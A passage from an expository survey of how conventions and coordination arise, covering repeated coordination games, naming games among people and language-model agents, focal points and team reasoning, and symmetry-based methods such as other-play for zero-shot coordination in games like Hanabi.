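Mailath adds that models of this kind suit large populations better than small groups. The agents treat the world as stationary and ignore how their own actions affect others, but two people who keep meeting would soon notice that each is reacting to the other.

### Randomise until you match

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) analyses two players with identical preferences who face the same coordination problem repeatedly, see each other's past choices, and have no shared names for the options. With two options, the optimal rule is to choose at random until the choices match.

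Suppose the first choices differ. If both players now stay put they differ again, and if both switch they merely swap. They match only if exactly one of them switches. Nothing distinguishes them, so they must use the same rule. If each stays with probability $q$, they match with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is largest at $q = 1/2$, where it is also 1/2. The first round has the same chance of success, so the expected number of rounds $T$ until they match satisfies

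$$T = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}T, \quad \text{so} \quad T = 2.$$

The chance that they are still mismatched after five rounds is $(1/2)^5$, about 3%. No rule can guarantee success by a fixed round. Two people who meet on a pavement have this problem when they keep stepping to the same side to let each other pass.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, worked out the best rules for any number of options. More options can make the problem easier. With three options, the players match in the first round a third of the time. Otherwise they have picked two different options, and both can choose the third in the next round. They need $\frac{1}{3} \times 1 + \frac{2}{3} \times 2 = 1\tfrac{2}{3}$ rounds on average, and never more than two.

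| Options | Best expected number of rounds | Rounds needed to be certain of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | no guarantee possible |
| 3 | 1⅔ | 2 |
| 4 | 2½ | no guarantee possible |
| 5 | 2⅓ | 3 |
| 6 | 2⅔ | no guarantee possible |
| 7 | 2 5/7 | 4 |

For six or more options the quickest rule on average is what Kuusisto and Rönnholm call wait-or-move. After a mismatch each player either repeats their own first choice or moves to the partner's, with equal probability, and they go on choosing between these two options until they match. With $m$ options the expected time is

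$$1 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) \times 2 = 3 - \frac{2}{m}.$$

For ten identical levers this gives 2.8 rounds, whereas players who kept pulling levers at random would need ten on average. But if each player copies the other's last lever, they swap levers forever.

After a match, the players still have to decide what to do next. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, argue that with two options, "repeat the match" and "alternate between the two options" are equally good rules, because either one succeeds every round if both players follow it. If one player repeats and the other alternates, the next round fails. More successes don't remove the problem, because any finite run of them fits more than one pattern. Goyal and Janssen conclude that the players cannot get from one success to a convention by reason alone, and that they need a higher-level convention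 about how to continue.

The objection does not apply when there are three options. After a first-round match, the other two options look alike, so the players can't agree on which one to switch to, and repeating is the only safe choice. The objection also doesn't affect Kuusisto and Rönnholm's results, since their game ends at the first match. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, studies games in which the players have to end up in different roles, and finds that a slight conflict of interest often leaves a single optimal convention where pure coordination leaves many. But Goyal and Janssen seem to be right about two options with no conflict. Most people would surely repeat what worked, but they would do so because repetition stands out.

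### How pairs build a convention

People who can talk can do more than make a single choice per round. In *Referring as a Collaborative Process*, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) gave pairs of students identical sets of 12 cards showing abstract figures made of geometric shapes. The students couldn't see each other, and one had to describe the figures so that the other could put them in the right order. Each pair did this six times with the same figures. The describer used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the last. One figure was first described as a person who seemed to be ice skating with both arms stretched out in front, and by the end it was "the ice skater". An outsider could easily have called the same shape something else, and a new partner who heard only the short name would have missed the exchanges that tied it to that figure.

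*From Partners to Populations* (Robert Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) explains such results with a Bayesian model. In the model, a speaker has beliefs about how people in general use words, and separate beliefs about each partner that change more easily. Success with one partner mostly changes the beliefs about that partner, so a pair can develop a private code. When several partners understand the same short name, the speaker starts to expect strangers to understand it too, so some of these codes can spread. In the paper's experiment, people went back to longer descriptions when they changed partners, but less so as they met more partners.

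Simpler learning may be enough in simpler tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Justin Bruner and colleagues (2018) in which people's behaviour in several small signalling games fitted the replicator dynamics well. In that model, a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average, and players don't reason about each other's beliefs.

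A machine that works with many people would benefit from keeping what it knows about a task when its partner changes. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Andy Shih and colleagues (2021) split an agent's policy into two parts. One part learns which actions make sense under the task's rules and stays the same for every partner, while the other learns a particular partner's habits. The agent then only has to learn a new partner part when it meets a new partner on a familiar task, and it can reuse an existing partner part when it starts a new task with a familiar partner. Shih and colleagues tested this on a simple choice task, a block-placing task and Hanabi, and found that their agents adapted quickly to new partners and could coordinate with old ones on new tasks without further training. The method requires training with several partners, because an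 agent cannot tell from one partner's play which habits come from the rules and which from convention.

### Naming games in populations

A convention between two people can spread to a whole population if they keep meeting others. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two members of a group, paired at random, each propose a name and are rewarded if the names match. Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran it online with groups of 24 to 96 people. The players saw a picture of a face, typed a name for it, and then saw what their partner had typed. They did not know how large the group was or that it might reach a consensus. When any two players could be paired, one name spread to the whole group. When players met only a few fixed neighbours, different names survived in different parts of the network. If players from two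 of these parts then met, each would use a name that had worked with their own neighbours, and the names would not match.

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) used language models instead of people in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In groups of 24 or more, the agents agreed on a common name although each remembered only its own recent encounters. The groups settled on some names much more often than others, even when an agent with no history had no preference between them.

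Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, then asked how this bias depends on group size. Their agents choose between two words, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt contains the rules and its last five encounters, but no information about the population. With two words there are only 1,365 possible memories, so the researchers recorded in advance how likely a model is to choose each word given each memory. They used these records to simulate large populations without running the model at every step. They did this for 11 word pairs and four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B), and each population contained copies of a single model.

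GPT-4o agents with empty memories chose about equally between "White" and "African". As the population grew, the share of runs that ended with everyone using "African" rose steadily:

| Number of agents | Share of runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a word that gets an early lead by chance soon fills most of the agents' memories. In a large group, these early leads average out, and the outcome depends on how the model responds to a memory containing both words. A model that has no bias when its memory is empty may still drop one word more readily than the other after a failure, and over many encounters this difference is enough to decide which word the group adopts. As in Young's model, random variation combines with a steady pressure towards one outcome. But here both words have the same payoff, so the pressure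 comes from the model's bias rather than the game.

A population can also adopt a convention that its members did not prefer individually. Llama agents with no history preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The population size at which the outcome becomes certain varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In large Llama populations, many runs never reached a consensus on "old" versus "young" or "less" versus "more". Testing one agent or a few is therefore a poor way to predict which convention a large population will adopt.

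Agents may agree sooner when their messages have some structure. In *SIGN*, Zhang and Woisetschläger (2026) had language-model agents play a naming game. Agents given a light schema for their messages reached up to 5.8 times as much agreement as agents using unconstrained language.

Flint and colleagues used only one model in each population, but their results suggest what could happen if models were mixed. When the choice was between "her" and "his", individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies. Yet populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". An agent that moved to a population using the other word would at first use the wrong word with everyone it met. It might soon pick up the local word, since it remembers only five encounters, whereas a self-play agent's code in Hanabi is fixed in its network's weights.

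## Focal points, salience and team reasoning

People often coordinate with a stranger the first time they face a problem, even though they have no shared history to learn from. The economist Thomas Schelling showed this with a set of questions in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one, two people have to meet in New York City but can't discuss where or when. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, although a library or a bar would have done just as well. Schelling suspected that the answer had something to do with his respondents living in New Haven, Connecticut. When he asked people to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. In another question, two people each claimed a share of $100 and got nothing if their claims totaled more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50.

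Schelling called such answers focal points, meaning options that stand out to all parties, so that each expects the others to choose them. A precedent, which is central to Lewis's account of conventions, can make an option stand out, but the people who said heads did not need one.

### Picking and matching

Perhaps people say heads because it comes to mind first, without thinking about their partner. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this by putting the same questions to two groups. The pickers could give any answer they liked, while the matchers earned money by matching an unknown partner. Asked to name a day of the year, about 6% of the pickers and 44% of the matchers chose 25 December. The pickers' most common number was 7, chosen by 11%, but 40% of the matchers chose 1. The most common colour was blue among the pickers and red among the matchers.

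The usual measure of agreement is the coordination index, the probability that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If $m_j$ of the $n$ people chose option $j$, it is

$$c = \frac{\sum_j m_j(m_j - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

In Schelling's sample, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so the probability that two different respondents drawn at random gave the same answer is $(36 \times 35 + 6 \times 5)/(42 \times 41) = 0.75$, compared with about 0.5 if everyone had tossed a coin.

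Mehta and colleagues distinguish three ways an answer can be salient. It has primary salience if it is what comes to mind when nothing depends on the choice. It has secondary salience for a player who expects the partner to give it without reflection and tries to match. It has Schelling salience if it follows from a rule that would work well if both players used it, such as "take the first number". The switch from 7 to 1 looks like Schelling salience, since a matcher who correctly predicted the pickers would have written 7. But the matchers may have wrongly believed that most people pick 1. Ruling that out requires measuring what people expect others to pick.

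### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Level-k models use only secondary salience to explain matching. A level-0 player ignores the partner and picks option $j$ with probability $p_0(j)$. A level-1 player believes the partner is at level 0 and therefore chooses the option with the highest $p_0$. A level-2 player believes the partner is at level 1 and so chooses the same option, as do players at all higher levels.

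In a cognitive hierarchy model, each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. If $f(h)$ is the true share of players at level $h$, usually a Poisson distribution, a level-$k$ player thinks that the share among potential partners is

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}, \qquad h < k.$$

In a pure coordination game, where every match pays the same, this changes nothing, because all the lower levels have the same favourite.

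In such models, a very small lead can produce a lot of agreement. Suppose 6% of level-0 players name 25 December, no other date is as popular, and 40% of players are at level 1 or above and know this. Then 25 December gets $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.06$, or about 44% of the answers, which happens to be what Mehta and colleagues found. The number question is harder to explain with these models, because they account for the switch to 1 only if players misjudge what others pick, or if the imagined level-0 player in a matching game differs from a real person who is merely picking.

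### Variable frames

In the economist Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory, a frame is the set of descriptions that come to a player's mind, and a player can only choose an option that the frame contains. Suppose two players try to pick the same square from three blue ones and a red one, and the reward for matching is the same whichever square they pick. Players who notice only that the objects are squares can do no better than pick one at random, so they match a quarter of the time. Players who also notice colour have two more options, "pick the red one" and "pick a blue one". They always match if both pick the red one, but only a third of the time if both pick a blue one, so red is the better choice.

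The theory also covers features that a partner might miss. Suppose there are six blocks, two red and four yellow, and one yellow block has a faint scratch. Everyone notices the colours, and each player notices the scratch with probability $v$. Players who miss the scratch pick a red block, because they are more likely to match on red than on yellow. Players who see it match with probability $v$ if they all pick the scratched block, and half the time if they pick a red one. The scratched block is the better choice only if $v$ is above 1/2, so a distinctive feature helps little if few people would notice it.

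The same redescription solves the ten-lever game because it makes "pull the odd lever" a separate option. But the theory still has to explain why players choose the better of two equilibria.

### Team reasoning and the Hi-Lo game

The Hi-Lo game is the simplest game in which this question comes up:

| | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Hi** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Best-response reasoning does not rule out Lo, even though choosing it seems absurd. A player should choose Hi only if they expect their partner to choose it with probability above 1/3, and the same is true of the partner. Each further step of this reasoning depends on another expectation about what the other player will do, so it never establishes that either should choose Hi. Both choosing Lo is also an equilibrium. *Explaining strategic coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) concludes that orthodox game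 theory gives players no reason to do their part in a solution as seemingly obvious as both choosing Hi. Harsanyi and Selten's payoff dominance principle does select Hi, but it is an additional assumption.

A player can stop the regress by assuming that the partner chooses at random. Hi is then worth 1 on average and Lo 1/2. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) describes this as a less exotic explanation than team reasoning. Oddly, though, it means that each player chooses correctly only by assuming that the other doesn't think.

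Colman and colleagues favour strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which players act as though their partner could foresee their choice and reply to it. On that assumption, choosing Hi yields 2 and choosing Lo yields 1. But the partner can't actually foresee the choice, so this seems to be no more than a useful habit of thought.

Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold developed team reasoning, in which a player asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do, given what I expect of the other player?" The player compares the possible combinations of actions, finds the one that is best for the pair, and does their own part in it. In Hi-Lo the best combination is Hi and Hi. Finding it doesn't require predicting what the partner will choose, so no regress begins.

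A player may still wonder whether the partner reasons as a member of the team. Sugden argued that people should act on team reasoning only if they have some assurance that the others will too, which brings back part of the original coordination problem. Bacharach treated it as a psychological fact that some situations make people think as members of a group. In his theory, team reasoners take into account that their partners may not reason this way.

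The stag hunt shows what difference this makes. With the payoffs used earlier, the pair's total is 8 if both hunt stag, 3 if they split up and 4 if both hunt hare. Suppose each hunter is a team reasoner with probability $\omega$ and otherwise hunts hare. If team reasoners hunt stag, the pair's expected total is

$$8\omega^2 + 3 \times 2\omega(1-\omega) + 4(1-\omega)^2 = 4 - 2\omega + 6\omega^2.$$

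If they hunt hare it is 4, so stag is better for the pair when $\omega$ is above 1/3. A hunter who cares only about their own payoff needs to be more than two thirds sure that the partner will hunt stag. Between these two thresholds, only the team reasoner hunts stag.

### Amsterdam and Nottingham

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested cognitive hierarchy theory against team reasoning in *Explaining Focal Points* by adding a guessing task to picking and matching. People guessed what a picker had chosen and earned money if they were right. If cognitive hierarchy theory is correct, people should choose much the same options when matching as when guessing, because both tasks depend on what an unreflective partner would pick. Team reasoners may instead choose an option that they expect few people to pick, provided that a rule singles it out.

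In the Amsterdam experiment, one list was Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon, Madrid and Mannheim. Only 17% guessed that a picker had chosen Mannheim, the only non-capital, but 44% chose it when trying to match. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, sorted the answers to all 14 Amsterdam questions by type for a comparison with language models. When people had to match, they moved towards the option that lacked a property the others shared.

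The Nottingham experiment supported the opposite conclusion. One of its lists was Berlin, Calais, Paris, Prague and Rome, where Calais is the odd one out in the same sense. Yet 51% guessed Paris, and 61% chose it when trying to match a partner. Bardsley and colleagues take both results as evidence of skill, since most people in each place found a way of thinking that the others there shared. The results don't show that Dutch and English students reason differently, because the lists also differed, and Paris may have been famous enough to make a cleverer rule unnecessary.

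Supporters of level-k models dispute the test. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, argue that a level-1 player can tell a matching game from a picking task, and may have different expectations of the partner in each. They also think that a choice between cities doesn't separate what stands out from what people like. Both points seem fair, but they make level-k models harder to refute. If picking doesn't reveal the level-0 player's choice, a modeller with no other evidence of it can adjust the assumed choice to fit the results. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) held that assumption fixed while people played coordination, discoordination and hide-and-seek games with the same labels. They found that one level-k model could not account for all three sets of results.

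### When famous options get in the way

People don't always use an odd one out to coordinate, even when they can see it. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) gave students in San Diego three cards, two with the names of US presidents and one with a Chinese city. Paired students each got $5 if they chose the same card. They shuffled the cards first, so they couldn't coordinate by position. Other students did the picking and guessing tasks, and another group had to find the card that differed from the others.

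| Cards | Guessed the city | Chose the city to match | Chose the city as the different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 76% | 74% | 94% |

With three obscure names, most students matched on Tianjin. With three famous ones, they did no better than chance, although nearly everyone could find the odd card when asked to. Gneezy and Rottenstreich think that fame leads people to consider what others would pick, and so distracts them from the rule that would have worked. The results for Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai don't fit cognitive hierarchy theory very well either. About half the students guessed Shanghai, so strategic players should have chosen it at least that often when matching. (Only 58 people played this matching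 game, so the shortfall may be noise.)

A second experiment with photographs counts against Bacharach's theory. When players chose between three female celebrities and an unknown man, only 25% chose the man, about as many as chose each of the women. Bacharach assumed that players often think of "pick a famous one" but not of "pick an unknown one". Even under that assumption, "pick the man" singles out one photograph, so the theory predicts that players would choose him.

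People who repeated the same choice got better at matching by learning a local convention, not by using the odd one out. Gneezy and Rottenstreich had people in groups choose seven times among the actors Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Adam Driver, with a new partner each time. After each round, the players saw how the whole group had chosen. The median rate of matching rose from 37% to 85%, mostly because people switched to whoever had been most popular at the start. The share choosing Driver, the only man, fell from 22% to 13%. Other groups saw six different sets, each with an odd one out, before choosing among the actors. They matched 34% of the time in that last round.

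### Small differences in payoff

Schelling expected focal points to survive some conflict of interest. "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal," he wrote. In one of his questions, matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reversed the amounts. Sixteen of the 22 people in one role and 15 of the 22 in the other still chose heads. But at those rates, one player from each role would match with probability 0.58, compared with 0.75 when the payoffs were equal, and no real money was involved.

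The effect can be much larger when people play for money. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs choose between the letters X and Y. When any match paid $5 each, a large majority chose X. In another version, one player got $5 for matching on X and $6 for matching on Y, and the other player got the reverse. Most people in each role chose the letter that paid them more, but when the larger payoff was only $5.10, most in each role chose the letter that paid them less. In both cases the two majorities chose different letters, so random pairs matched less than half the time, which is worse than if they had tossed coins.

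Level-k reasoning can produce this reversal. Suppose a level-0 player chooses the letter that pays them more with probability $p$, slightly above 1/2. A level-1 partner who gives way expects $5p$, and one who insists on their own favourite expects $6(1-p)$. Giving way is better only if $p$ is above 6/11, or about 0.545. If the larger payoff is $5.10 instead of $6, the threshold falls to about 0.505. So if $p$ is 0.52 and most players are at level 1, most will give way when the payoffs differ by ten cents but insist when they differ by a dollar. The letter itself matters only as a tie-breaker when the payoffs are equal.

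Team reasoners should have ignored the ten cents and chosen X, so the result is awkward for the theory of team reasoning. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* reports that higher stakes made people more likely to match on the salient label when payoffs were symmetric, but had no effect when payoffs were asymmetric. This suggests that weak incentives alone don't explain why people fail to coordinate on the label when payoffs are asymmetric.

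Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, examined when people reason as a team. In one of their games, a match on the first option pays the two players 10 and 9, a match on the second pays 9 and 10, and a match on the third pays 8 and 7. The first two are mirror images. If both players choose between them at random, they match half the time and expect 4.75 each, so the third option is better for the pair. People rarely choose it. Faillo and colleagues found that players were more likely to reason collectively if the best option for the pair also divided the payoffs more equally, and less likely if both players would get more from a match on another option, as is the case with the odd lever in the lever game.

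Feeling close to a partner seems to matter only a little to whether people choose as a team reasoner would. *Testing team reasoning* (2022), which studied games whose options differed only in their payoffs, reports a correlation of 0.18 between how close people felt to the other players and how often they made such choices. An attempt in the same study to create a sense of group identity did not have the expected effect. In two experiments by Colman and colleagues, on games without an obvious best outcome, each of the theories explained some of the choices, and level-1 reasoning was the most common. This evidence suggests that people use more than one kind of reasoning, but none of the theories can yet predict which kind a particular stranger will use.

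### Focal points for software agents

Maier Fenster, Sarit Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed in 1995 that software agents could coordinate without communication by looking for focal points. If two robots have to choose the same object from a room, each examines the objects' properties and goes to the one that stands out most. Kraus and colleagues later set out four principles for identifying focal points, which Aharon and colleagues also use. An object can stand out because it is the only one with some property, the only one without a property that the rest share, in the middle, or at an extreme.

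Robots that follow these principles can coordinate without a shared numbering of the objects only if they perceive the same properties and give them similar weight. If one robot can detect colour and the other only size, they may choose different objects for equally good reasons, like the players who did and didn't see the scratch.

An agent that has to match people's choices can learn from those choices how much weight to give each focal property. Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2011) trained programs to predict human choices, describing each option by its focal properties, such as how unusual or how central it was. These programs predicted correctly 40% to 80% more often than programs trained on the raw descriptions. The approach amounts to learning a best response to a human population, and it requires records of what similar people chose.

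In the zero-shot problem that Hu and colleagues pose, designers have no such records. Without shared labels, their agents could not even coordinate on heads.

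## Other-play and other methods based on symmetry

Designers who share no labels can still use the structure of the game, as in the example of the odd lever. Hu and colleagues built other-play on this idea. It removes the reward for any habit that works only when both players label things the same way.

### Symmetries and the other-play objective

A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Formally, it consists of one-to-one maps of the states, the actions and the observations onto themselves, all written $\phi$ for short, such that

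$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a), \quad R(\phi(s), \phi(a)) = R(s, a), \quad O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = O(o \mid s, a)$$

for all states, actions and observations. Suppose a robot has to reach the middle of a square room. If we mirror the room and swap the commands "left" and "right", the task is the same as before. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because the rewards would change. In Hanabi the symmetries are the $5! = 120$ ways of permuting the colours. The ranks have no such freedom, since every stack runs from 1 to 5.

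A symmetry also turns one policy into another:

$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi(a \mid \tau).$$

If $\pi$ hints red to mean "play your newest card" and $\phi$ swaps red and blue, then $\phi(\pi)$ hints blue to mean the same thing. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Other-play maximises the average return when a random symmetry relabels the partner's policy:

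$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries, each equally likely. A pair that always pulls the same 1-point lever has a self-play score of 1. But a random relabelling sends the partner to any of the nine levers, so the pair's other-play score is only 1/9. A pair that pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0.9 either way.

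The case for this objective rests on two facts. Relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their return, so $J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)) = J(\psi(\pi_1), \psi(\phi(\pi_2)))$ for any symmetry $\psi$. And if we apply one fixed symmetry after every member of $\Phi$, we get the members of $\Phi$ again in a different order. Together these give

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2 \sim \Phi}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_2(\pi_2))\right],$$

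which is what two players would earn if each relabelled their own policy at random. Designers without shared labels are in this position, because a training method that cannot use labels is as likely to produce $\phi(\pi)$ as $\pi$. The best they can do is choose the $\pi$ with the highest average. Hu and colleagues conclude that if everyone uses other-play, no designer gains by changing to another method, and that no other stable agreement on a method pays more. Their argument quietly assumes that only one policy, apart from relabelled versions of it, has the highest other-play score.

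Other-play requires few changes to self-play training, because any self-play algorithm can maximise its objective. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a relabelling for each player and uses it to translate everything that player sees and does. In Hanabi, one copy of the agent may see a card as red while the other sees it as green. If one copy hints red to mean "play your newest card", its partner sees a red hint only one time in five, so the code rarely earns any reward and disappears during training. Ranks look the same to both copies, so a rank hint can still carry extra meaning. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained this way tend to hint the rank of a playable card, and that their partners will often play it without knowing its colour.

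### Hanabi with other agents and with people

Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD, with and without the extra task of predicting whether a card is playable. Each row of the table covers 12 models.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
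| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play barely lowered self-play scores. Without the extra task, though, its cross-play score was still more than eight points below its self-play score. The models with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while larger networks developed different strategies. One model used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours cannot disrupt this code, since every colour has the same meaning.

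For a first test with people, the researchers recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and without being told anything about either. Two different people played each deck, one with each bot. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot, though teams kept their points when this happened. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

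Hu and colleagues chose the self-play bot for its good cross-play score, which made it a harder baseline to beat. But they downloaded it from earlier work and trained the other-play bot themselves with the extra task, so the difference may not come from relabelling alone. They also mention an older hand-written bot, designed to play with people, that had averaged about 15 points. The other-play bot scored about the same without hand-written rules.

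An agent that avoids arbitrary codes will not understand a partner who uses one. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) raises this objection to symmetry-based methods in general. It applies to any partner with settled conventions, such as a person from an experienced group of players.

### The two-stage lever game

Treutlein and colleagues showed that the hidden assumption in the argument for other-play can fail. In their example, two players each pull one of two identical levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 otherwise, and each sees which lever the other pulled before the second round.

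Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so both players choose at random and match half the time. After a mismatch, neither player has a special role, because Treutlein and colleagues' version of other-play also swaps the players. As in Haller and Crawford's problem, they can do no better than to choose at random again, which gives an expected reward of 0 in the second round. After a match, they can be sure of matching again. The best possible return is

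$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Two policies achieve this. In "repeat", players who have matched pull the same lever again. In "switch", they both move to the other lever, which is just as clear an instruction when there are only two. Relabelling the levers does not turn one policy into the other, so other-play has no reason to prefer either. But a player who repeats will always miss a partner who switches after a match, and their expected return is

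$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If each training run learns "repeat" with probability $r$ and "switch" otherwise, the expected cross-play score is $\frac{1}{2}(2r-1)^2$. This equals 1/2 only if all runs learn the same policy, and it is 0 if the two policies are equally likely. In the experiments, different runs did learn different policies. This flaw in the algorithm is an instance of Goyal and Janssen's puzzle about how to continue after a success. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the eight-point gap in Hanabi may have the same cause. If so, better optimisation would not remove it.

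### The label-free coordination game

To state the problem exactly, Treutlein and colleagues define the label-free coordination game. Its players are the designers, and their strategies are training methods. Chance gives each designer $i$ a copy $D_i$ of the game $D$ with everything renumbered at random. The designer trains a whole team on this copy, translates the result back with a map $f_i$, and keeps one agent. For two designers with methods $L_1$ and $L_2$, the payoff is

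$$U(L_1, L_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[J\big((f_1\pi)_1, (f_2\pi')_2\big)\right], \qquad \pi \sim L_1(D_1), \quad \pi' \sim L_2(D_2).$$

The label-free coordination problem is to find the method $L$ with the highest $U(L, L)$. A method that sometimes learns "repeat" and sometimes "switch" maximises the other-play objective on every run, but does not solve this problem.

The remedy is to break ties. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, ranks them by an agreed function and keeps the top one. The function must give the same ranking however the game is numbered and must have a single winner. In the two-stage game, it could favour "repeat", the policy whose actions in the two rounds are more alike. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free coordination problem, and that no designer gains by abandoning it if the others use it. The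 designers then get the best possible other-play score, which is 1/2 in the two-stage game.

In practice, the agreed function was a neural network with random weights, generated from a fixed seed. The researchers first replaced the labels in a game's history with numbers giving the order in which the items first appeared. The network then turned each history into a number, and the policy with the highest average was chosen. With up to 32 policies to choose from, cross-play scores came close to the optimum.

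But agreeing on a random network is just as arbitrary as agreeing to pull the first lever. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the formal problem does not capture the aim of zero-shot coordination, because its optimal solution relies on the kind of prior agreement that this aim excludes. A shared preference for simple policies would be a more natural tie-breaker, and it would justify "repeat".

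Another of their games shows that tie-breaking can't always help. One player has an extra task in a third round, so the two players are no longer interchangeable. Under the policies with the best other-play score, one particular player switches after a first mismatch and the other stays. Treutlein and colleagues would rather have both players randomise, since it seems arbitrary which of them should switch. They seem to be right, because a stranger could as easily expect the player with the extra task to stay as to switch. But randomising scores lower, so no optimal solution to the formal problem does it.

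### Equivariant networks

Other-play only trains an agent to respect symmetries, and the agent may learn this imperfectly. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) instead builds the symmetries into the network. A policy is equivariant if $\phi(\pi) = \pi$ for every symmetry $\phi$. In Hanabi, this means recolouring everything the agent sees recolours its actions in the same way and changes nothing else.

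Any network can be made equivariant by averaging. If $f(a, \tau)$ is the network's score for action $a$ after history $\tau$, the averaged score is

$$S(f)(a, \tau) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} f(g(a), g(\tau)).$$

The program runs the network on each recoloured version of the situation, translates the answers back to the original colours and averages them. For the guarantee to hold, $G$ must be a group, so that applying two of its relabellings in a row gives another one in $G$. Averaging over all 120 colour permutations takes a lot of computation, so Muglich and colleagues used groups of five and ten permutations. They trained agents with random relabellings from these groups and applied the averaging after training.

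With the group of ten, the average cross-play score rose from 15.32 under other-play to 16.08, and the share of games in which the team lost all its lives fell from 30.8% to 19.7%. The standard errors of the two scores are 0.65 and 0.42, so the gain in points could be due to chance. Equivariance doesn't guarantee good play, since an agent that acts completely at random is also equivariant. The method still needs a list of symmetries, though the list can be partial.

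### Learned symmetries

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, have each designer's program find its own relabellings by trial and error. They also relax the definition. An expected return symmetry need not leave the game unchanged. It only has to turn every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one:

$$\Phi^{\mathrm{ER}} = \{\phi : \phi(\pi) \in \Pi^* \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi^*\}.$$

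Here $\Pi^*$ contains the best policies among those that favour good actions but still try every action some of the time. Without this exploration, a relabelling could pass the test even if it scrambled an agent's responses to situations the agent never encounters.

Suppose matching on one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and matching on another gives the same reward one step later. Swapping the actions changes the game's rules, so the swap is not an ordinary symmetry. But the two conventions are worth the same, and self-play could produce either, so an agent should be ready for both. The set of relabellings should be neither too narrow nor too broad. If it contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, other-play is just self-play, and if it contains every possible transformation of policies, the agent learns to play with a partner that mostly plays badly.

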